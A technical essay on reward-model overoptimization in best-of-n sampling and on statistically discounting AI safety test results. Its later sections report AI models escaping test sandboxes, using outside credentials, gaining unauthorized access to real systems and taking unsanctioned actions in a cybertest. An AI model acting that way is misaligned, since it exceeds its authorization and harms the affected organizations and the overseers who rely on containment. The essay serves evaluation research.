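Yang and colleagues instead subtract a penalty, k times either the variance or the standard deviation. They tested this with a small reward model, a larger gold model, and 12,500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, the winner's gold score started to fall when n was large, and the penalty considerably reduced this loss. Averaging several reward models also did much better than using one, and adding the penalty improved the average further. The experiment covered a range of values for k, but a developer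 without a gold model would have to choose one without knowing which works best. The benefit of any penalty also suggests that the scores of unusual outputs were too high on average, which would not happen if the scores were correct posterior means.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the prior into the reward itself. Their model describes each output by a set of non-negative features and multiplies them by weights that are the same for all outputs. The features and weights are both random quantities, with priors that push most of them toward zero. This shrinks the components of the score and is intended to remove features that only happened to accompany good answers in the training data.

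On test pairs whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length, compared with 0.12 for the new model's. In a best-of-n test, the gold scores of the ordinary model's choices fell as n grew, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold scores. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from modeling uncertainty and how much from dropping misleading features. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead updates the distribution of the reward from a few example preferences supplied with the prompt.

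### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Rules that subtract a penalty for uncertainty are called pessimistic. Like shrinkage, they lower noisy scores, but the two methods can choose different outputs. The table uses the same two outputs as before, which have different reliabilities. If quality has a variance of 0.6, the errors in their scores have standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.51.

| | First output | Second output |
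|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Posterior mean | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Score minus one standard deviation | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Score minus two standard deviations | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The first output wins under a mild penalty and the second wins under a stronger one. Shrinkage removes a fixed share of a score's lead over the average, so it takes more from higher scores, while the penalty doesn't depend on the score. Below the average, shrinkage raises a noisy score and a penalty lowers it further. A penalized score can be a good basis for choosing an output, but it isn't a forecast of quality. If all outputs are equally uncertain, neither rule changes the winner.

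*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a pessimistic rule that needs no estimate of the error variance. The researchers train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. When the prediction is poor, the output is probably unusual, so they subtract λ times the prediction error from the score. They train the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also test it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best of 512 outputs.

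| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The combined rule gained almost 10 points on GSM8K, but the penalty alone gained nearly as much there and did better on the other two tasks. The penalty alone can't be correcting errors in the reward, because it ignores the reward and picks the most typical output. It more likely helps because typical outputs are more often correct. In a Bayesian model, an output's typicality would then belong in its prior mean, and the posterior mean could use it without a separate penalty.

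Other results in the paper also suggest that the prediction error doesn't measure statistical uncertainty. Larger predictors matched the reward model's representations more closely but led to worse choices, apparently because they also predicted unusual outputs well. In one example, the output that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a wordy wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing outputs in the right format.

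### Whether best-of-n sampling is the wrong rule

Researchers disagree about whether developers should replace best-of-n sampling altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it is suboptimal under realistic conditions. They judge a reward model by its average squared error on the language model's ordinary outputs, and a selection rule by the expected quality of the output it selects.

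A reward model can have a small average error and still make serious mistakes. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the model scores 99% of outputs correctly but gives a perfect score to the other 1%, which are worthless. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Yet when the best of 100 outputs is chosen, there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one of these mistakes, and with 1,000 outputs it is almost certain. The normal discount would be much too small.

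Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall in quality below ¼ × √(C × ε²), where ε is the typical error and C measures how selective the ideal policy is. For a policy that always returns one of the best 1% of outputs, C is 100, so with a typical error of 0.1, no rule can guarantee a shortfall below 0.25. Their pessimistic rule comes close to this limit. It accepts outputs at random with a probability that rises with the score, and a setting limits how far the results can move from the language model's usual outputs. On GSM8K, best-of-n sampling became more accurate and then less accurate as n grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy didn't fall.

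Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper and *From Curiosity to Caution*. They object to measuring the reward model by squared error, because multiplying all scores by ten would change the error but not which output wins. They instead measure the reward model by how often it misjudges which of two typical outputs is better, and the selection rule by how often its output beats a typical one (its win rate). They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n sampling is optimal if the developer chooses n well, and the earlier pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse. They add that well-tuned best-of-n sampling had mostly done better in practice too, with either better results or fewer samples.

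The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. A win rate doesn't reflect the size of a loss, so a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one lost comparison. Expected quality is the better measure for a developer who worries about rare but serious failures, and it depends on the size of the reward model's errors as well as their number.

According to both papers, quality can fall when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n sampling whose win rate provably doesn't decline as n grows, but it too has a setting that the developer must tune. Developers can't use the winning output's reward score to choose n, because that score rises with n whether or not quality does.

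## When a very high reward score stops being evidence of quality

Shrinkage based on normal distributions reduces every output's lead over the average by the same proportion, however large the lead is. This is correct if quality and scoring errors are both normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, an extreme score is often the result of error. The proportion removed then has to grow with the score, and picking the highest-scoring output from a larger sample can lead to a worse choice.

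The blog post *Bayesian surprise* (2017) gives the intuition using a single observation very far from what we expected. Suppose the true value is normally distributed and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces huge values. The best estimate is then close to the prior mean, almost as if we had observed nothing. If instead the true value follows the Cauchy distribution and the errors are normal, the best estimate is close to the observation. We attribute the surprise to whichever of the two is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) trace the conditions under which this happens to 1970s research by Dawid and O'Hagan.

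### Expected quality at each score rank

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model by a curve, Q(u), which gives the average true quality of outputs at rank u. An output's rank is the share of the language model's outputs to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower, so a rank of 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%.

An output at rank u wins if the other n − 1 outputs all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n outputs can be the winner, so the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1), and

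expected quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

With n = 1, all ranks count equally, so the result is the average quality. With n = 64, the top 1% of ranks gets 47% of the weight.

One more output changes the result only if it beats the current best. The gain from going from n to n + 1 outputs is

∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u),

where u^n is the chance that all n outputs so far rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one ranks above it. This weight peaks at u = n/(n + 1). Whether a hundredth output helps therefore depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the start of the top 1%.

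Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected quality, plotted against n, has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, adding outputs never lowers the winner's expected quality. If Q rises and then falls, the winner's expected quality has a single peak, and a developer can stop at the first n where another output no longer raises it.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same weights a year earlier in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They list four possible patterns as n grows: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and steady decline. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. This is too strong, because Q itself can turn several times. Suppose average quality is 0.5 for the lowest-scoring 90% of outputs, 0.9 from there to the top 0.1%, 0.1 from there to the top millionth,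 and 1 within the top millionth. The winner's expected quality is then 0.54 at n = 1, 0.82 at 100, 0.11 at 10,000 and almost 1 at ten million.

### Three kinds of error

The shape of Q at high scores depends on how fast large errors become rare. Suppose half of all outputs are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of one. If an output scores s, the error is s − 1 if the output is good and s if it is bad. The odds that the output is good are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors.

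With normal errors, these odds are e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as the score s rises. An output that scores 2 has an 82% chance of being good, and one that scores 5 has a 99% chance.

The density of a Laplace distribution falls by a constant factor per unit of distance from its center. The odds are then 4.1 to 1 at any score above 1, so the probability stays at 80% as the score rises.

In a Student-t distribution, the density of large errors falls only as a power of their size. With three degrees of freedom, the odds at a score of s are [(1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²)]². The probability peaks at 87%, at a score of about 1.6, then falls to 70% at a score of 5 and 60% at 10, because an error of 10 is only slightly less likely than an error of 9.

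The table shows the chance that the best of n outputs is good, calculated by numerical integration.

| n | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| 100 | 94% | 80% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 80% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 80% | 57% |

The normal and Student-t columns are the same to the nearest percent at n = 10, but at n = 10,000 the Student-t winner is little better than a random output.

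Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any quality measure with an upper and a lower limit, as long as the errors are independent of quality. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls for very large errors. At the highest ranks, expected quality approaches

average of (R × e^(λR)) / average of e^(λR),

where R is the quality of a random output. Normal errors have an infinite λ, and the result is the best possible quality. Laplace errors have a finite λ, which gives a plateau between the average and the best. Heavy-tailed errors have a λ of zero, and the expected quality returns to the prior mean.

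With heavy-tailed errors, ranking outputs by posterior mean gives a different order from ranking them by score, even though all the scores are equally noisy. In the Student-t example, an output that scores 2 is a better choice than one that scores 10. If a developer knew the error distribution and picked the output with the highest posterior mean, the chance of a good output would rise toward 87% as n grew. The decline in the table comes from choosing by raw score. Developers rarely know the error distribution, so they usually limit n instead. In the example, the best n is about 10. For noisier scores, Gui and colleagues calculate a best n of 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five.

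### When bad outputs get the noisiest scores

A high score can mislead even when errors are normally distributed, if their size depends on quality. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean score of good outputs but only 2.5 above that of bad ones, so an output with that score is almost certainly bad. The highest-scoring output is good 59% of the time with two or three outputs, 47% with ten, 11% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand. With ten or more outputs, picking one at random is more likely to yield a good one.

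Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, the expected quality at the highest ranks approaches the quality level whose errors have the largest standard deviation. For a very high score s, the log density at a level with error standard deviation σ is roughly −s²/2σ², and quality adds only a term proportional to s. So as s grows, a wider spread eventually outweighs any difference in the means. If the noisiest level is below average quality, selecting the highest score from a large n does worse than choosing at random.

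Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one output to two helps exactly when the reward model prefers a random correct answer to a random wrong one more than half the time. For large n, the upper tails decide. If both groups have normal scores, correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

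n = exp(d² / 2w²),

where d is the difference between the means and w the difference between the standard deviations. With a mean difference of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, this gives an n below 2. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it gives about 3,000. A modest error in the estimated spreads can therefore change the answer by orders of magnitude.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) brought the idea that the error's tail decides the outcome into research on reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They looked mainly at training with a reward model, but they also analyzed selecting only outputs that score above a threshold. They proved that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality returns to the prior mean as the threshold rises. If the errors have a very light tail, such as a normal distribution's, and quality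 has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They also found that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked approximately normal. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall under heavy optimization, which can't happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and their counterexample shows that a little dependence is enough to erase the gains from optimization. In it, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have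 a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one unit of average quality, and all other outputs get exact scores. The errors average zero at every quality level, but nearly all extreme scores belong to mediocre outputs, so expected quality returns to the average at very high scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, the largest errors occur mostly at low quality, and selecting for ever higher scores drives quality to zero, its lowest possible value.

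### Simulating 162 combinations

Gui and colleagues simulated all 162 combinations of nine kinds of error, three distributions of quality and six levels of correlation between score and quality. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

The main distribution of quality is uniform with a standard deviation of one, and it accounts for 54 combinations. Quality never declined with normal errors and showed no clear decline with Laplace errors. It clearly declined in all 24 combinations that used Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it eventually returns to the average.

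A better reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5 (a reliability, or squared correlation, of 0.25), quality peaked at n = 12 and had fallen 0.50 by n = 512. With a correlation of 0.95 (a reliability of 0.90), it peaked at n = 32 and fell 0.30.

Quality clearly declined in 17 of 54 combinations when it was normally distributed, compared with 24 when it was uniformly distributed. A normal distribution puts no upper limit on quality, so a very high score more often reflects truly high quality.

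In twelve further combinations, the errors were normal, with a standard deviation that rose or fell with quality. In all six where the standard deviation rose, quality improved up to n = 512. In four of the six where it fell, quality clearly declined, and in the worst case it ended below random choice. One of those four reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Learning the correction from labelled outputs

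A developer can estimate Q without assuming any distribution for quality or errors. As in the earlier comparison with a gold reward model, this requires outputs with both reward scores and trusted labels, say 256 for each of many prompts. The developer sorts each prompt's outputs by reward score and averages the true quality at each rank across prompts.

The resulting curve serves the same purpose as the normal discount, by replacing a winner's reward score with the average quality of labelled outputs at the same rank. A weighted average of the curve gives a forecast for any n up to 256. The curve uses only ranks, so the reward model's units don't matter. The top of the curve is the least certain because few labelled outputs lie there. The forecast is also an average over prompts, so it can be wrong for a single prompt.

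Khalaf and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing n, called HedgeTune. It looks for the n at which the winner's expected quality stops rising:

∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The same method can tune soft best-of-n sampling, which picks each output with probability proportional to e^(c × score). All outputs are almost equally likely to be picked when c is small, and the sampler almost always picks the top scorer when c is large.

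One experiment used 60,000 outputs to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, among the top scorers only, a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a well-tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on a gold model's labels. Some of these small models were misleading at every n, and for those the best setting was to ignore the score and return a random output.

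### Where real reward models failed

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in existing reward models. They generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. None showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. The only clear decline occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 0.06 by n = 256, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, but 5.4 points more often when the question was included.

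The missing question does not fully explain the decline. When a placeholder replaced the question and the chat format stayed the same, the decline was small and not statistically significant. In the failing version, the answer was formatted as a user's message, which may have distorted the reward model's scores. This test confirms the link between the rank curve and the decline, but nobody would normally use a reward model this way.

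A second test used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models released in 2024. Its five tasks cover math, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Testing 13 reward models on each task gave 65 combinations. In six of them, all on the programming task MBPP+, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than average.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Best n | Loss in correctness from best n to n = 32 |
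|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 0.076 |

Four of the six reward models scored wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so choosing the highest-scoring output made results worse even with only two outputs to choose from. This failure is more basic than that of a reward model that is accurate overall but unreliable at very high scores, and an ordinary accuracy test would have caught it. The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code with documentation. These features may have raised their scores, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

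### A cap on n, tested on new prompts

To test whether the rank curve leads to better decisions, Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts into halves. If the top four of the 32 responses were correct less often than average in one half, they capped n at the value that worked best in that half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured correctness on the other half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

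The cap raised correctness by an average of 0.092 in the six failing combinations and 0.0085 over all 65. Soft selection, tuned on the same data, also gained 0.092 in the failing combinations but slightly less overall, at 0.0068. The cap's advantage is that it leaves n unchanged for reward models with no sign of trouble.

Low accuracy on pairs was nearly as good a warning sign as the top of the rank curve. When a half-sample where the cap clearly helped was compared with one where it didn't, the first had the higher risk 98% of the time according to the rank curve and 97% of the time according to accuracy on pairs. Chance could explain that difference. Only nine of the 130 half-samples clearly gained from the cap, too few to show how often the rank curve reveals a bad tail that accuracy on pairs does not.

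A cap also applies only to the kind of outputs used to set it. The programs that Eurus scored in the top eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A developer who changes the language model should therefore estimate the curve again.

### Judging the tail from scores alone

Labels are expensive, and two methods try to do without them. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, decide separately for each prompt how far to trust the top scores. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and measure how the highest ones spread out below the maximum:

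κ = average over the top K outputs of ln[(1 − score of output K + 1) / (1 − score of this output)].

Hsu and colleagues set K to the square root of n. If κ is small, high scores are rare and the method behaves like soft best-of-n sampling. If κ is large, many scores are close to the maximum, and the method moves toward a pessimistic rule that favors top scores only mildly. They call this second case a heavy tail, but the tail is in the scores, whereas in the Student-t example it was in the errors.

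Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 outputs on math and multiple-choice questions. Ordinary best-of-n sampling typically improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and didn't decline later. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 outputs.

Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and use their formula for n to decide when to stop. This assumption would fail for the four reward models that gave wrong programs higher scores than correct ones.

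Any method of this kind depends on a guess about how scores relate to quality, because the same set of scores can come from a reward model whose top choices are excellent or from one whose top choices are worthless. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores as a warning sign in the PPE test, it ranked a case where the cap helped above one where it didn't only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They couldn't run Best-of-Tails itself on these data, so the result doesn't settle how well it would have done.

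### Why a pool of 256 outputs can't vouch for 10,000

Labels have a limit of their own. If two rank curves differ only in the top share δ of outputs, and quality runs from 0 to 1, the winner's expected quality under the two curves differs by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^n.

Suppose a reward model fails only on its top 0.01% of outputs. This can change the expected quality of the highest-scoring of n outputs by at most 0.003 at n = 32 and 0.025 at n = 256, which is hard to notice. At n = 10,000, the change can be as large as 0.63.

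Gui and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. For any pool size, some rank curve matches the observed results arbitrarily closely up to that size but returns to the average beyond it. A tiny share of heavy-tailed errors among normal ones is enough to cause this. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extend a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

They also suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of bad outputs that score above each level. If the errors are independent of quality, the plot bends downward for normal errors, becomes a straight line for Laplace errors and flattens for heavy-tailed ones. A developer can spot a heavy tail this way before correctness starts to fall, but only if the labelled bad outputs include some of the rare large errors.

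## Discounting the published safety results of the best models

A safety test of a whole model usually produces a count, such as 5 failures on 500 prompts. The sampling error of a count follows from the number of prompts, so it is much easier to estimate than the error of a reward model. The prior is harder to estimate, because an analyst may have data on only one or two dozen other models, and those models may differ from the new one in important ways.

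### Shrinking a failure rate

Failure rates can't be negative and are often close to zero, so a normal prior fits them badly. The beta prior from the leaderboard simulation suits them better. It gives a true failure rate p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). A model with that rate fails on x of N prompts with a probability proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(N−x). The product of the two is another beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + N − x. Its mean is the same formula as before, with x now counting failures:

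posterior mean = (x + a)/(N + a + b).

The prior has the same effect as a + b extra prompts on which the model failed a times.

Here is a constructed example. Twenty models each answer their own random set of 500 prompts. Their failure rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the variance of the scores is 2.25. Sampling error accounts for about 0.04 × 0.96/500, which is 0.77 in squared percentage points. That leaves 1.48 for the true rates, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. For a beta distribution with mean m and variance v,

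a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

This gives a + b = 258, with a = 10.3 and b = 247.8. The reliability is 500/758, or 0.66. A model that failed on 1% of its prompts gets an estimated failure rate of 2.0%. The same formula barely changed the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where the models differed much more.

With only 20 models, the prior is uncertain. The observed variance has a standard error of about a third of its value, so reliability could easily be 0.5 or 0.74 instead of 0.66. The estimate for the 1% model would then be 2.5% or 1.8%.

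Shrinkage also makes the worst model look safer, by lowering its measured rate of 8% to an estimated 6.6%. This is right on average if the prior is right, but a model can also score badly because of a defect that the others lack.

An unsuitable prior can make a shrinkage estimate misleadingly low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. Combining this result with the constructed prior above would lower the estimate to 6.4%. The formula produces this figure even though the prior describes a different kind of test and should not be used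 here.

### A model with no failures

If one of the 20 models had no failures at all, its posterior mean would be 10.3/758, or 1.4%. The conventional calculation looks for the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 0.6%.

The shrunken estimate is more than twice this upper limit of 0.6%. Part of the gap is expected, because the limit applies to a model named in advance. Dividing the 5% by 20 to cover all 20 models at once raises the limit to 1.2%, which is still below the shrunken estimate.

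Under the prior, each model has only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of passing 500 prompts without a failure, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 1 in 4,000. If a model does pass all 500, the analyst should doubt the prior before doubting the result. A failure rate of 1% or less is less surprising, because under the prior there is a 14% chance that at least one of the 20 models does that well.

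Efron's method of letting a candidate partly opt out of its group works well here. Suppose the analyst initially gives each model a 5% chance of being unlike the others, with a true rate that could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. For a model with a clean test, that chance rises to 89% and the estimated rate falls from 1.4% to 0.3%. The estimate for the model that scored 1% stays at 2.0%, because that score is compatible with the group. If the initial chance were 1%, the clean model's estimate would be 0.6%, so the estimate still depends on the initial chance the analyst chooses.

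Some failures are too rare to measure usefully with a test of this size. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a random sample of 500 such transcripts would have about a 1% chance of containing an incident.

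The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The resulting rate of four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million, means little because the scan included many kinds of transcripts in which such an incident may have been impossible. The choice of which transcripts to count changes the rate by a factor of more than 2,000, far more than any shrinkage would.

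### Which models to compare with

The prior should describe a group of models whose true failure rates would be plausible for the new model. The group could be older models, models from the same developer, or all models that took the same test. Results from a single developer show how much the choice of group matters.

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. The test deliberately weakens the sandbox and places something useful outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

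Suppose the developer's next model does this in 5 of 500 scenarios, or 1%. The table shows the estimate under three priors. The standard deviations in the first and last rows are assumptions, because two similar models, or a single one, provide little information about the spread.

| Comparison group | Prior mean | Standard deviation (points) | Prior's weight, in scenarios | Estimate for the new model |
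|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 3.2% | 1 | 309 | 1.8% |
| All three models | 15.1% | 20.7 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Mythos 5 only | 39% | 5 | 94 | 7.0% |

Adding Mythos 5 to the two recent models raises the prior mean almost fivefold, yet it lowers the new model's estimate from 1.8% to 1.1%. This happens because one very bad model makes the prior so wide that it hardly shrinks any estimate. A developer could therefore make a new model look better by including a bad old one in the comparison. The last prior is clearly wrong for the new model, because it predicts about 195 failures and the model had 5 in the test.

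Duplicate models can also distort the shrinkage. Pogorelec notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. An analyst who enters both as separate models would underestimate how much models differ, and would shrink the scores too much.

An analyst can also shrink the new model's rate toward a regression prediction, as the Census Bureau did for small places. The regression could use each model's release date, developer or training method, so that the analyst can learn from older models without treating them as interchangeable with the new one.

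The sandbox results show how badly a prediction from earlier models can miss. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the current version of the test Anthropic runs on new models before deployment. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test covers more than 1,700 scenarios and separates three kinds of behavior: trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is outside it, and doing so without reasonable authorization. The rate of unauthorized use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Continuing that trend would have predicted about 6% for Mythos 5.2, but the actual rate for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

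The researchers don't fully know why the newer models did better, though they think training on respecting boundaries may have contributed. If a change in training lowered the rate, the older models' results are weak evidence about the newer models. The next change could also raise it, so the prior should be wide even when the last few models have similar scores.

When setting the prior, the definition of a failure matters as much as the choice of models. The recent models that rarely misused outside resources still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. The prior also has to match the conditions of use. When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules in the system prompt, gave models a way to report weaknesses and checked actions before they ran, unauthorized use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced all 1,700 scenarios,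 zero failures would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. Anthropic cautions that none of these rates can be read as the risk in ordinary use.

### The chance that the rate is too high

A posterior mean is enough for a release decision if harm rises in proportion to the failure rate, but often it doesn't. A contract may set a maximum rate, or the developer may have only enough staff to handle failures up to some level. The developer then needs the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit, which is calculated from the whole posterior distribution.

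Suppose holding back an acceptable model costs H and releasing an unacceptable one costs R. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

chance that the true rate exceeds the limit < H/(H + R).

If a bad release does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when this chance is below 5%. The table gives the exceedance probabilities for the constructed group of 20 models.

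| Failures in 500 | Measured rate | Posterior mean | Chance that true rate exceeds 2% | Chance that true rate exceeds 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.0% | 48% | 4% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.7% | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | 4% | 4.0% | over 99% | 93% |
| 40 | 8% | 6.6% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model with five failures still has a 48% chance of a true rate above 2%, because few models in the group have rates below that. The chance is this high even though a model with a true rate of 2% would fail five times or fewer in only 6.5% of tests. In the table, the worst model's estimate also drops from 8% to 6.6%, but this does little harm to the decision because its true rate is almost certainly above either limit.

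Two models with the same posterior mean can carry different risks. A model with 5 failures on 500 prompts and one with 96 failures on 5,000 prompts both have a posterior mean of 2.0%, but the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 2.5% is 17% for the first and 1% for the second.

### Choosing a shortlist

In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) use exceedance probabilities to select the best members of a group. They treat selection as a compound decision, in which the analyst applies one rule to a set of similar decisions to do well overall. Their rule ranks each candidate by the probability that its true value lies in, for example, the best 10% of the distribution.

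They prove that if all scores are equally noisy, this gives the same order as both the posterior mean and the raw scores. The orders can differ when some tests are longer than others. Suppose one model in the constructed group has 69 failures on 5,000 prompts and another has 2 failures on 500. Their posterior means are 1.5% and 1.6%, so the first model ranks slightly higher. But the second model has a 7% chance of a true rate below 1%, while the first has almost no chance. Someone looking for exceptionally safe models should look more closely at the second, while someone who mainly wants to avoid a rate above 2.5% should prefer the first.

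The probability used to rank candidates has to be the probability of passing the limit that matters for the decision. Gu and Koenker give an example in which 85% of candidates have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and the sizes of the measurement errors vary widely. The aim is to find the top 5% while keeping wrong choices to at most 10% of those selected. Ranking candidates by the probability that they belong to the top 5% found 69% of the best ones, compared with 39% when they were ranked by the probability that their true value is above zero.

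Even the best rule makes many mistakes when the scores are noisy. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with equal variance, 53% of the candidates selected as the top 10% don't belong there. That share is 42% when the variance of the true values is twice that of the errors, which is close to the ratio in the constructed example, and still 30% when it is five times. At these higher ratios, most of the wrongly selected candidates are close to the cutoff.

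A buyer can also use these probabilities to limit the length of a shortlist. Suppose the buyer wants models with true failure rates below 3% and will accept a shortlist where, on average, 10% of the models exceed that rate. The three safest-looking models have 5, 8 and 10 failures on 500 prompts, and their chances of exceeding 3% are 4%, 15% and 28%. The first two average 9%. Adding the third would raise the average to about 15%, so the buyer should stop at two, even if the budget allows more.

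### Releasing whatever passes

A developer that releases every model with a low enough measured failure rate is selecting on a threshold, as geneticists do when they report only significant variants. The published failure rates of released models are therefore lower, on average, than their true rates.

Suppose models come from the constructed prior, the developer wants a true failure rate of at most 2%, and a model passes if it fails on at most 10 of 500 prompts. About 8.5% of models pass. Their measured failure rates average 1.65%, but their true rates average 2.45%, and about three quarters of them have true rates above the 2% limit.

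The pass mark therefore has to be stricter than the limit. If the limit is a true rate of 3% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it, a model should pass with at most 5 failures on 500 prompts, a measured rate of 1%. With 5,000 prompts, the pass mark can rise to about 2.5%.

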